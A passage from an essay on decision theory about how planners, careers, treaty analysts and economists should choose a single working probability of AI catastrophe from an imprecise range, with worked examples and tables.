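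The objection is right about this reasoner. But many planners don't have an exact credence, and someone whose credence is 1 to 20% can't simply use it. If she accepts a single figure, as Lennertz proposes, she can choose in the ordinary way. This answers the charge of redundancy, but only for people whose range contains the threshold. Elga would see this answer as a concession that they are not perfectly rational. The answer also leaves open whether accepting a single figure is the best way for them to decide.

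Another reply is that real people, unlike ideal reasoners, need time and effort to think. Suppose the graduate could spend a month studying the arguments, after which she expects her credence to be either 1% or 20%, with equal probability. If she chooses now, she can use the average, 10.5%, and take the safety job, for an expected 2.1 units. If she studies first, she will take the ordinary job half the time, for 1 unit, and the safety job half the time, for 4, which averages 2.5. Studying therefore gains her 0.4 units on average, and if she would lose more than that by giving up the month, she should choose now using the rough figure. (If she expected to end up at either 8% or 40%, she would take the safety job in both cases, so studying wouldn't improve this decision.) Analysts call this a value-of-information calculation, and *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* recommends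 one before any deeper analysis.

The time and effort of further thought justify stopping at a rough figure, even if more thought would have produced an exact one, but not planning on a figure the planner already thinks is wrong. They are also a weaker excuse when more is at stake, since a government deciding for millions of people can usually take a month to think.

Joint planning is the best reply, because it applies even to people with exact credences and unlimited time. Suppose the three trustees of a charity have credences of 2%, 6% and 15%. Each would know what to do alone, but the charity has one budget. If all three vote on each proposal, the result is the same as planning on 6%, because proposals with a threshold below 6% get at least two votes and the rest don't. But if the trustee at 15% misses a meeting, the other two will deadlock on every proposal with a threshold between 2%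 and 6%. Staff planning hiring and reserves several years ahead would do better with a figure the trustees have agreed in advance. The trustees therefore have a reason to plan on a shared figure, but not to change their own credences.

### Belief and plausibility

Some analysts prefer not to reduce the evidence to one probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, and that probability is better suited to randomness. His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the Belief in a star, Lohn's term for the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. At least two faces have no star, so the Plausibility of a star, which is whatever the evidence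 doesn't rule out, is 4/6. Someone who wants a probability might use only the visible faces and say 1/3.

Lohn writes such an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that the event will happen, the certainty that it won't, and the remaining ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 for the die. The same probability can therefore represent very different states of evidence. An expert who says 25% for AI catastrophe might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which makes the Plausibility of catastrophe 25%. She might instead mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which makes it 99.7% because she thinks she knows almost nothing.

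Separating Belief from probability could help people find out what they disagree about. Lohn takes the probabilities of 25% and 0.1% for the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, and shows that both groups could in theory have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. They would then differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Judging by the arguments each group gave, he expects that their Beliefs differ too. He suggests that officials keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Those questions take very little effort to ask, and the answers would be useful even to someone who never does the mathematics.

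Another problem is that the combined Belief depends on how an analyst reads the experts and which rule she uses to combine them. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If they have no view on how the rest divides between catastrophe and no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead 85% and 80% sure that there will be no catastrophe, they conflict to degree 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29, and agree on catastrophe to degree 0.03. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this dependence on the analyst's choices is an important shortcoming, and that putting numbers on Belief is as much an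 attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as estimating a probability.

He doesn't offer a rule for choosing an action. Suppose the graduate assigns 0.01 to the danger, 0.80 against it and 0.19 to ignorance. Her Belief is 1% and her Plausibility is 20%, so she still can't choose between the jobs. Lohn's formula turns the assessment into a probability of about 1.2%, so she should take the ordinary job. If she splits her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, she gets 10.5% and should take the safety job. Acting on Plausibility alone would be worse, because any catastrophe is 100% plausible when there is no evidence at all.

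### Choosing without a single figure

The graduate could also apply a rule to her whole range. The rule that Lennertz calls Permissive allows any option that comes out best at some figure in the range. It doesn't require her to claim more precision than she has, and it rules out options that lose at every figure. But it allows both jobs, so it doesn't help her choose between them, and it would let Elga's bettor refuse both bets. It can also forbid sensible compromises, such as phoning the friend in the case of the team that is either 1% or 99% likely to have won, because phoning isn't the best option at either figure.

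A more cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst result anywhere in the range. The ordinary job is worth 1 unit throughout and the safety job could be worth as little as 0.2, so the graduate takes the ordinary job. If she also counts the harm that the danger would do whichever job she takes, say 1,000 units, both jobs have their worst result at 20%. The total there is −199 units with the ordinary job and −196 with the safety job, so by the same rule she takes the safety job. The harm is the same for both jobs and shouldn't affect the choice, so a rule that gives a different answer when she counts it is hard to trust.

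Looking for another option is often better. Planners who practice what they call decision making under deep uncertainty look for options that do reasonably well across many scenarios, without first deciding how likely each one is. Suppose a third employer offers the graduate a job in computer security. The job would be worth 0.9 units if the danger isn't real and 12 if it is, because the skills would help protect AI systems.

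| Probability that the danger is real | Ordinary job | Safety job | Security job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 3.12 |

The security job is the best of the three at 1, 5 and 10%, and at 20% it is still worth over three-quarters as much as the safety job. She can take it without deciding which figure in her range is right, though she would give up 0.88 units if that figure turned out to be 20%. This result also depends on which probabilities she chose to include. If she had added 60%, where the safety job is worth 12 units and the security job 7.56, the security job would look less attractive.

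*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that it is unreasonable to consider AI risk negligible, and also unreasonable to ignore it if it isn't. This argument needs only a risk that isn't negligible, but what counts as negligible depends on the cost of the precaution. If preventing a catastrophe is worth 1,000 units, a measure certain to prevent it is worth buying when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1% if the measure costs 1 unit, but only above 10% if it costs 100. A risk that isn't negligible may therefore justify a research grant without justifying a halt to AI development.

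Some decisions have no good compromise. A legislator voting on a bill to halt the training of larger AI systems can't add a milder bill to the ballot. If halting is justified at a 20% probability of catastrophe but not at 1%, and her credence covers both, she will have to settle on a figure or vote without one.

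## Choosing the working probability

The legislator voting on a halt to AI training may have to settle on a single figure from her range of 1 to 20%. Before she does any arithmetic on that range, she needs to specify which event it covers, by what date, and under what laws. People who talk about AI catastrophe often leave out all three.

### Fixing the event, the period and the policies

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that anybody will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, by 2035, and a 60% chance by 2100. She thinks that if anybody does, there is a 30% chance that people will soon lose control of their future for good, which includes a 10% chance that they will die out. Her probability of extinction is then 1% by 2035 and 6% by 2100. Her probability of a permanent loss of control by 2100 is 18%, or 30% if she assumes superintelligence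 will be built. She could give any of these four numbers as her p(doom) without changing her beliefs.

*Stop talking about p(doom)* lists four things people mean by the term: AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years, everyone dies shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), or everyone dies shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. It counts about ten more. Two people with different figures may disagree about whether today's language models can become AGI, or about how hard superintelligence will be to control, and they can't tell which from the figures. One commenter invents a conversation in which Alice says 90% and Bob says 5%. Both expect AI to take power away from people without killing them, but only Alice counts that as doom, so they never discuss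 their real disagreement about how bad it would be. A commenter on *stop talking about p doom* points out that the date matters too, since someone who thinks that language models won't lead to AGI, but that real AGI would be hard to align with human wishes, may give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

Vagueness about which event a probability refers to matters more in planning than in conversation, because planners multiply the probability by a payoff, and both must refer to the same event. Someone deciding whether to pay into a pension needs the chance of a catastrophe before she has spent the money. A manager deciding whether to approve a safeguard needs the chance of a catastrophe that the safeguard could prevent, which may not include one that starts in a rival's laboratory. A graduate who values a safety job at 20 units "if the danger is real" needs the chance that the danger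 is real, which is higher than the chance of catastrophe if people may avert some real dangers. If they avert half of them, a 10% chance of catastrophe means a 20% chance that the danger is real, so using 10% would halve her estimate of the job's value.

A probability of catastrophe also depends on what people are expected to do. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints a thread in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asks people to stop exchanging these numbers, partly because the useful probability of doom is conditional on some action. Suppose the legislator puts the risk at 20% without the halt and 2% with it, and thinks the halt is 90% likely to become law. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If she uses 3.8% as the risk that the halt would address, she will conclude that it can remove at most 3.8 percentage points, when by her own estimates it removes 18. The more confident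 she is that her colleagues will pass the law, the less need she will see for it. She should instead use two probabilities, one if the halt passes and one if it fails.

The post suggests separating the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the chance all things considered. A commenter replies that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the risk, and that listeners will mistake it for the speaker's overall forecast. Planners can avoid most of these problems by naming the policies they are choosing between. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. That question produces a list of options, but it also needs a target probability, since other commenters asked whose policy he meant and whether it had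 to bring the probability down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, and that most have had no training in calibration, the skill of matching their confidence to how often they are right. He thinks that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may do "violence to your own mind". Neel Nanda, another prominent researcher on AI risk, refused to give an interviewer his figure because he wasn't confident in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. These are mostly reasons not to report a number as one's credence. They count for less against a working probability, which doesn't have to express anybody's intuitions. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues, however, that among people who know the term, stating a number makes it slightly quicker to see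 people's positions and what their disagreement depends on.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate even when the event is precisely defined. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that the probability of a one-off event depends on how the event is classified. Extinction caused by AI could be a case of new technology going wrong, of a catastrophe for a species, or of an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different figure. The essay treats this as a reason to distrust all such figures. It is at least a reason to expect a range, so we need a way to choose a figure within it.

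### The middle of a range

The midpoint is an obvious working probability for a credence of 1 to 20%, but it depends on the scale. It is 10.5% in percentage points and about 4.8% in log-odds. The range alone gives no reason to prefer either, and a planner who thinks some parts of the range are more likely than others will want to use that opinion too.

Suppose the manager thinks a full inquiry into the danger would be equally likely to conclude that the probability is 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% or 20%. The mean is 7% and the median is 4%. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), which is about forecasting quantities such as sales, treats the choice of a single number as a decision that depends on the loss from errors. The mean is best if the loss grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if the loss grows in proportion to the error.

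A single yes-or-no choice depends only on the mean. At the inquiry's five possible conclusions, the manager's safeguard (cost 5 points, worth 100 in a catastrophe) gains −4, −3, −1, 3 and 15 points, which averages 2. She would also gain 2 points on average if she were sure that the probability was 7%. The safeguard's value rises in a straight line with the probability, so the low and high conclusions balance out around the mean, however widely they are spread. She should therefore approve the safeguard, although she would reject it if she planned on the median. (The spread would matter if she could wait for the inquiry, as it did when the graduate could study first.)

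The mean and median can be far apart, as in the latest AI Impacts survey, where they were 18.3% and 10%. An analyst who faces a single yes-or-no choice and thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. Analysts often prefer the median because a few extreme answers have little effect on it. That is sensible if they think those answers are less likely to be right, but then they should say so.

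Someone with a truly imprecise credence has no settled opinion about how likely the different parts of her range are. If she treats them as equally likely, she is accepting those weights as well as the figure she calculates from them, and she should check what happens with other weights.

### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose a regulator has to hire inspection teams now for next year, when the inquiry will report. She will then need one team for every percentage point of risk it finds. Each team she doesn't need wastes £1 million, and each team she lacks costs her £9 million because she has to find it in an emergency. Planning on a figure one point too low therefore costs nine times as much as planning on one a point too high.

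She can start from the bottom of her range and ask whether to hire one more team. The extra team wastes £1 million if the inquiry's figure turns out to be lower than the number of teams she already has, and saves £9 million if it turns out to be higher. She should keep hiring until a lower figure is nine times as likely as a higher one, which happens when the inquiry's figure has a 90% chance of being below her number. More generally, if each point too low costs *k* times as much as each point too high, the best working probability is the *k*/(*k* + 1) quantile of what a full inquiry might conclude, which is the value that the inquiry's figure has a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of falling below. If every figure from 1 to 20% is equally likely, the rule gives these results.

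| Cost of a point too low, compared with a point too high | Quantile | Working probability |
|---|---|---|
| One-third as much | 25th percentile | 5.75% |
| The same | 50th percentile | 10.5% |
| 3 times as much | 75th percentile | 15.25% |
| 9 times as much | 90th percentile | 18.1% |

The regulator's mistakes will cost her about £8.6 million on average if she plans on a probability of 18.1%, and about £23.8 million if she plans on 10.5%. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) credits the rule to Koenker and Bassett (1978) and mentions electricity grid operators, who must decide how much reserve power to hold.

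The rule doesn't apply to the manager's safeguard, although missing a safeguard that was needed is much worse than buying one that wasn't. She isn't trying to match a quantity to the inquiry's answer, and the 100 points already include the harm of going without a safeguard that was needed. Suppose every probability from 1% to 20% is equally likely and the safeguard costs 15 points. It is worth 10.5 points on average, so she should refuse it. If she used the 90th percentile, she would value it at 18.1 points and buy it, losing 4.5 points on average.

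### Splitting a budget

A foundation often has to decide how much to spend on a danger, where the manager only had to decide whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose it divides its money between work that is useful only if the danger is real and work that is useful only if it isn't. Suppose also that each doubling of the money spent on either kind adds the same amount of value, so that the value of the work is the logarithm of the spending. Let *p* be the foundation's credence that the danger is real, and *r* the share of the budget that it spends on the danger. Apart from a constant that depends on the size of the budget, the average value of its spending is

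*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)

This is highest when *r* equals *p*. A foundation with a credence of 5% should spend 5% of its money on the danger, so here the working probability and the budget share are the same number. If the foundation uses a different *r*, it loses

*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

compared with the best split, a quantity that information theorists call relative entropy. A loss of *L* on this scale is as bad as losing a fraction 1 − e^(−*L*) of the whole budget. With a credence of 5% and a working probability of 10%, the loss is 0.05 ln(0.5) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9), or 0.0167, which is the same as losing about 1.7% of the money.

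| Working probability, with a credence of 5% | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 39% |

A figure that is too low does more damage here than one that is too high by the same amount. Using 1% instead of 5% costs 4% of the budget, while using 9% costs only 1.1%. A foundation that is unsure of *p* should still use the mean of the figures it thinks possible, rather than the cautious end of the range, because the average value of any given split is linear in *p*.

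If the foundation has only a range of 1 to 20% and no idea how likely the figures within it are, it could choose the share that minimizes its largest possible loss. That share is about 9%, and the foundation loses no more than about 6% of its budget wherever in the range the right figure is. With a round 10%, the largest loss is about 7%. Because this method compares each split with the best one for the same probability, it isn't distorted by harms that would happen whatever the foundation did. Those harms did distort the simpler worst-case rule in the graduate's case.

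Cosmos Institute objects that people treat figures for AI catastrophe as casual shorthand or as inputs to calculations, whichever is more convenient. It argues that a rough heuristic doesn't belong in an expected value calculation, and that a figure that guides policy has to meet a much higher standard. The example of the foundation suggests that a rough number can be a serious input if the planner has checked how much would be lost if it were wrong. But the foundation's losses are small partly because the example assumes that returns diminish logarithmically. If returns didn't diminish at all, the foundation should put its whole budget into whichever kind of work had the higher average return, and an error of a few points in the probability could send all the money to the wrong one. The logarithm also exaggerates the harm of spending nothing on the danger, which it treats as infinitely bad.

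The essay recommends that institutions fund a variety of approaches, start with cheap and reversible measures, and demand visible progress before committing more. It notes that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability of the next one. This is good advice for the foundation too, but it would still have to decide how to divide its spending among the approaches. Under the assumptions above, someone could infer a working probability from the shares it chose.

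### Shared figures and round figures

The charity trustees with credences of 2%, 6% and 15% can use the same formula to work out how much of the budget each would consider wasted under a shared figure. At their average, about 7.7%, the trustee at 2% will think the charity is wasting 3.1% of its budget, the trustee at 15% will think it is wasting 3%, and the trustee at 6% will see almost no waste. If arguing for another month would cost more than that, they should all accept 7.7%, even though none of them has that credence.

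A figure shared among strangers is harder to justify. If an analyst uses 10% because his readers will recognise it, they can compare his report on one law with somebody else's report on another that uses the same probability. But the survey's 10% isn't tied to a date, so it can't simply go into a model of deaths before 2050. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests a different reason for borrowing a figure. People who won't study the arguments themselves can reasonably defer to a rough consensus of people they trust, though it doesn't extend this to mainstream AI experts, many of whom seem to pay the arguments little attention. Other people's greater knowledge is a reason to believe their figure, whereas needing to work with them is only a reason to accept it.

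Rounding saves effort and often does almost no harm. A foundation that has a credence of 9% and uses 10% loses less than a tenth of 1% of its budget. In a yes-or-no choice, rounding matters only if it moves the figure across the decision threshold, near which the two options are almost equally good. For a safeguard worth 100 points, rounding by one percentage point can lose at most 1 point. Rounding very small probabilities is riskier. Rounding 0.4% up to 1% moves it by less than a point but makes every safeguard look two and a half times as valuable, and rounding it down to zero makes them all look worthless. Rounding to 0.5% would be better. When everyone's life is at stake, even a small rounding error can also cause a large loss in absolute terms.

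Lennertz also mentions that if someone has an exact credence and two options come out exactly equal, she might accept a probability slightly above or below that credence just to break the tie.

### Counting caution twice

The foundation's formula assumed that the two kinds of work matter equally. Suppose instead that work on the danger, if the danger is real, matters ten times as much as the other work does if it isn't. The best share of the budget to spend on the danger is then 10*p*/(10*p* + 1 − *p*), which is 34% for a credence of 5%. The foundation should spend about seven times as much on the danger as before, although its credence is still 5%.

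The director now decides that 5% is complacent when the stakes are so high, and uses 20% instead. Under the formula, he should then spend 71% of the budget on the danger. But the factor of ten already accounted for the stakes, as the graduate's 20 units did, so he has counted them twice. Judged by his actual credence of 5%, the new split is as bad as losing a quarter of the budget.

Organisations can easily add a safety margin several times over, even when everyone acts reasonably. A researcher doubles her probability estimate to be safe, an analyst doubles the estimated damage, and a finance director doubles the budget they recommend. The final budget is eight times what the evidence supports, though each of them only wanted to be twice as careful. They could avoid this by passing on estimates without a margin and letting one person add it at the end. If the calculation accounts for the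 stakes separately, the margin should usually go there, because other people may reuse the probability in decisions with different stakes.

### Caution at every step

Some analysts estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, such as somebody building a powerful enough system, the system having harmful aims, and nobody stopping it. Suppose an analyst has five such steps, and his credence in each, given the steps before it, is 50 to 80%.

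| Figure used at every step | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the range, 50% | 3% |
| Middle of the range, 65% | 12% |
| Top of the range, 80% | 33% |

An analyst who uses 80% for all five estimates to be careful gets 33%, which assumes that every estimate is at the worst end of its range. If all the figures in each range are equally likely and the five estimates vary independently, the 90th percentile of the result is about 16%, half as much. The quantile rule gives that figure to someone who considers each point of underestimation nine times as bad as a point of overestimation. Bratman's builder was also too cautious. With the same nine-to-one ratio, he could have planned on about £133,000 instead of £150,000. An analyst who uses 50% at every step for fear of sounding alarmist makes the same mistake in the other direction and gets 3%.

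The extremes are more plausible if errors in the five estimates share a cause. For example, the analyst may be misjudging how fast AI is improving, which might push all five in the same direction. If the estimates rise and fall together exactly, the 90th percentile is 27%.

His figures also show why planners can't use the midpoint of the range for every probability. The midpoint of 3 to 33% is 18%, but multiplying the midpoints of the five ranges gives 12%, so a planner who always used the midpoint would have two probabilities for the same catastrophe. According to Lennertz, Joyce and Moss have both pointed out that this rule is incoherent as a general guide for rational believers. The analyst should carry the ranges through the calculation and choose a figure only once, at the end, for the probability on which the decision depends.

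### Reasons that don't count

Raising money is not a good reason for choosing a working probability, unlike unequal losses, coordination and saved effort. Suppose a charity whose trustees have a credence of 3% finds that donors give more if it plans on 20%. The trustees will also use the figure to decide how to spend the donations. If both kinds of work matter equally, the budget formula implies that they will waste about 12% of the money. Raising 14% more would make up for this, but the donors would have given because of a number that the trustees chose in order to persuade them. The figure's effect on donors has no bearing on how to divide the budget, whereas the harm from a shortfall does. The trustees can check their choice by asking whether they would be happy to explain it to the people who rely on it. They could tell donors that a shortfall would be nine times as bad as a surplus,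 but they would hardly want to say that they chose 20% to raise more money.

Status is harder to spot because few people admit, even to themselves, that they care about it. Yudkowsky complains that p(doom) functions socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". *Stop talking about p(doom)* says that many people use a high figure to show that they belong to the group that worries about AI, and mentions a half-remembered online joke about people whose figures were too low for the group's cuddle pile. Social pressure can also lower figures, for instance in a company where people make fun of "doomers". A figure picked up from friends may look like the trustees' shared figure, but the trustees share one because they have a single budget to divide. Someone choosing her own career has nothing to coordinate with her friends, and she might ask herself whether her figure would change if she had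 different ones.

A planner also shouldn't choose a probability because it leads to the decision they want. If a company would have to delay a product at any probability above 2%, and it uses 1% to avoid the delay, it has decided to release the product and then picked a probability to fit. It has still learned that its threshold is 2%, which is useful. It now needs a reason to think the right figure is above or below 2%, and the cost of the delay can't be that reason because the threshold already accounts for it.

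## Using a working probability in careers, policy analysis and companies

People who choose a working probability honestly can still misuse it, by applying it to a decision they didn't have in mind or by keeping it after their reasons for choosing it no longer apply. How easily this happens depends on who else relies on the figure. A woman planning her own career can drop her working probability of 10% without telling anyone. When a policy analyst publishes a figure, strangers may use it in their own work. A company's managers choose assumptions that employees have to follow even if they disagree.

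### Careers

The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who had announced just after winning a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he agreed to help because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it.

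He also calculates that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The only figure he clearly believes is the world's population of a little over eight billion, which the calculation uses but he doesn't state. The 0.1% is a hypothetical for which he offers no evidence, so the eight million is hypothetical too. Elsewhere he mentions a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone within five years, but only to ask whether he could face his grandson if he came to believe it and did nothing.

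None of these is an estimate of the danger, and his calculation doesn't need one if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, because the size of the reduction is then enough. If mathematicians instead removed 0.1% of whatever risk there is, the expected number of lives saved would be about 820,000 at a risk of 10% and 82,000 at a risk of 1%. Anyone who thinks of safety work this way needs a working probability to estimate the lives saved.

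The calculation also covers mathematicians as a group, while Gowers was deciding about one seat on one panel. If his seat accounted for a ten-thousandth of the total, it would still save 820 lives in expectation for a few days' work. But any project that might affect everyone will pass this test once somebody assigns it a small percentage. The test doesn't help Gowers choose between working on AI and working on climate change, which had worried him more until recently, and it leaves out the chance that the institute's work makes things worse. He has a more modest case for joining that doesn't depend on the 0.1%. The seat takes little of his time, he can resign, and agreeing to take it prompted him to read the arguments. He admits that he had been resisting this, partly because he feared they would leave him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid.

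Changing jobs is a bigger commitment than joining a panel. The graduate with two offers put the probability *p* that the danger is real between 1 and 20%. She valued the ordinary job at 1 unit and the safety job at 20*p* units, so the safety job was the better choice if *p* was above 5%. If she accepts 10% as her working probability, she should write down what the figure is for, such as "choosing jobs until October 2028". That figure wouldn't cover decisions about her pension or having children.

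She should also look for a first step that she can undo. Suppose the 20*p* is an average, because she has an even chance of being good at the work, which would make the job worth 40*p*, and an even chance of being no use, which would make it worth nothing. She could find out by taking leave from her ordinary job for a six-month placement, which would lose her 0.1 units, and go back if she is no use. The placement is then worth 0.5 × 40*p* + 0.5 × 1 − 0.1, or 20*p* + 0.4 units. This is 0.4 units more than going straight into the safety job at any probability, and it beats staying put whenever *p* is above 3%, whereas going straight in does so only above 5%. If the right figure is 1%, she will lose 0.4 units by trying the placement, half of what she would lose by going straight in.

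| Step | What she loses if she turns back | What would stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Evening course, months 1 to 3 | Some evenings | A working probability below 3% |
| Placement, months 4 to 9 | 0.1 units | Finding out that she is no good at the work |
| Permanent safety job, from month 10 | Her place in the old job | A working probability below 2.5% |
| Review, October 2028 | Nothing | |

She should bring the review forward if new evidence shifts her range enough to exclude 10%, or if something changes the payoffs, such as a flood of new researchers into the field. The payoffs are more likely to change, because in six months of doing the work she will learn a good deal about her own abilities and perhaps very little about the future of AI. Alarming news coverage isn't a reason for an early review unless it includes evidence she didn't have.

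Career advice is easier to use and revisit if it includes its figures, because a reader who disagrees can substitute her own. The Effective Altruism Forum post on the expected impact of a safety career included its figures.

IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of extinction in less than a decade above 50% and hasn't paid into his American retirement account for about ten years. The 50% is a credence, so it ought to affect his savings as well as his work, and it is high enough to justify not contributing if a pension is worth about twice what he pays in. The graduate has no such reason to copy him, because she accepted 10% only for choosing jobs, and ten years of missed contributions would be hard to make up.

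### Policy analysis: a treaty between rivals

An analyst usually accepts a probability for the sake of one argument, and readers need to grant it only while following that argument. But an analyst can mislead many more people than the graduate can.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip was used. Two rival powers could use such chips to check that both were keeping an agreement on AI safety. An appendix examines whether either power would gain by secretly breaking it and starting a race.

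Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth *w*, and losing it is worth 0. A race leads with probability *d* to a catastrophe that ruins both sides, which is also worth 0. If the first side to cheat has a chance *q* of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth *w*(1 − *d*)*q*. Neither side gains by cheating as long as this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that *w* is at most 1.5 and that *d*, their P(doom), is at least 10%. The agreement then holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. They think inspectors could probably detect cheating too quickly for anyone to be that confident of winning.

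They give two reasons for the 10%. First, the median respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Those researchers were allowing for possible cooperation between countries and probably weren't counting smaller catastrophes such as a war between great powers, so the figure for an unrestricted race should be higher. Second, governments would be unlikely to negotiate such a treaty unless they were already worried, so cases in which everyone thinks the risk is low don't matter much to the analysis.

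The first reason is evidence about how dangerous a race would be. The second is about the scope of the question, and someone who thinks the real danger is 1% could accept it. The model should use each government's own estimate of the risk, because a government will go by that when deciding whether to cheat. The treaty could fail because one leader thinks the risk is 1%, even if it is really 30%. The researchers' median is useful only to the extent that governments listen to researchers.

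Aarne and Petrie test how much the assumption matters and find that at 5% the bar for cheating falls only from 74% to 70%. They warn that the analysis is much more sensitive to the value of winning, and that at *w* = 2 cheating becomes very tempting unless *d* is at least about 33%. Apart from the 74% and 70%, the figures below also follow from the same condition.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Cheating pays above this chance of winning, if winning is worth 1.5 | The same, if winning is worth 2 |
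|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 51% |
| 5% | 70% | 53% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% |
| 33% | Over 99% | 75% |

Someone who thinks 10% is ten times too high should therefore have little reason to dispute the conclusion, at least if winning is worth only 1.5. They may have more reason to dispute the value of losing. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, and winning is still worth 1.5, the bar falls to 61% at a *d* of 10% and to 51% at 1%. This makes the agreement weaker at both values of *d*, and the choice of working probability matters more.

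The appendix also mistakenly says that no chance of winning would justify cheating if *d* is above 1/*w*. The condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*w*, which is 33%, not 67%, when winning is worth 1.5. The mistake makes the treaty look less secure than the model implies, but it doesn't affect the 74%.

A state that is well ahead is harder to persuade to join the treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one with an 80% chance of winning might still do so. If winning is worth 1.5, joining requires a *d* of about 17%, so their own 10% isn't enough, although the weaker state could offer concessions. Anyone who uses the 10% for this second question would need to justify it again.

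### Policy analysis: how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period if nobody spends anything to prevent it. He also cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions weren't about a ten-year period.

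American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones lowers this figure because part of each person's life will already have passed when the danger arrives, and because he assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk. This leaves a benefit worth about 60% of a year's GDP. He then assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. In his baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

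The first four rows of this table are his results. The last comes from putting 10% into his equation and leaving everything else alone.

| Risk if nothing is spent | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | About 40% |

Multiplying the risk by ten, from 1% to 10%, multiplies the best share by only about two and a half, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people with less to live on. At the bottom of the table, the best share falls to zero. With Jones's other assumptions, that happens at a risk of about 0.24%. The sceptical group in the 2023 collaboration put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, so its members could accept the rest of the model and still conclude that the government should spend nothing.

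Jones doesn't claim to know that the risk is 1%. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he said that "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to want to act, and that he can't say exactly how much spending is right. He chose 1% because it is conservative for his argument. Unlike Bratman's builder, someone arguing for more spending should take a figure near the bottom of the plausible range, so that readers who think the risk is higher will accept the conclusion too. The same 1% would be a poor choice for an official deciding how many inspectors to hire, because in that decision underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it.

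An analysis that uses a low probability may still make other assumptions that aren't cautious. Nobody has measured how much risk a trillion dollars of safety work would remove. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, Jones's best share falls to 5.9%, and if the risk is also only 0.5%, it falls to zero.

Jones tests this by running the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. On average the best share is 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it is zero. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average is 20.7% and the best share is zero in about an eighth of the runs. Each run finds the best policy for a government that knows its own risk and how well its spending works, but a real government has to pick one share without knowing either. With the same ranges in Jones's equation, the best single share is between 10 and 11%, a little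 higher than his 8.1% average.

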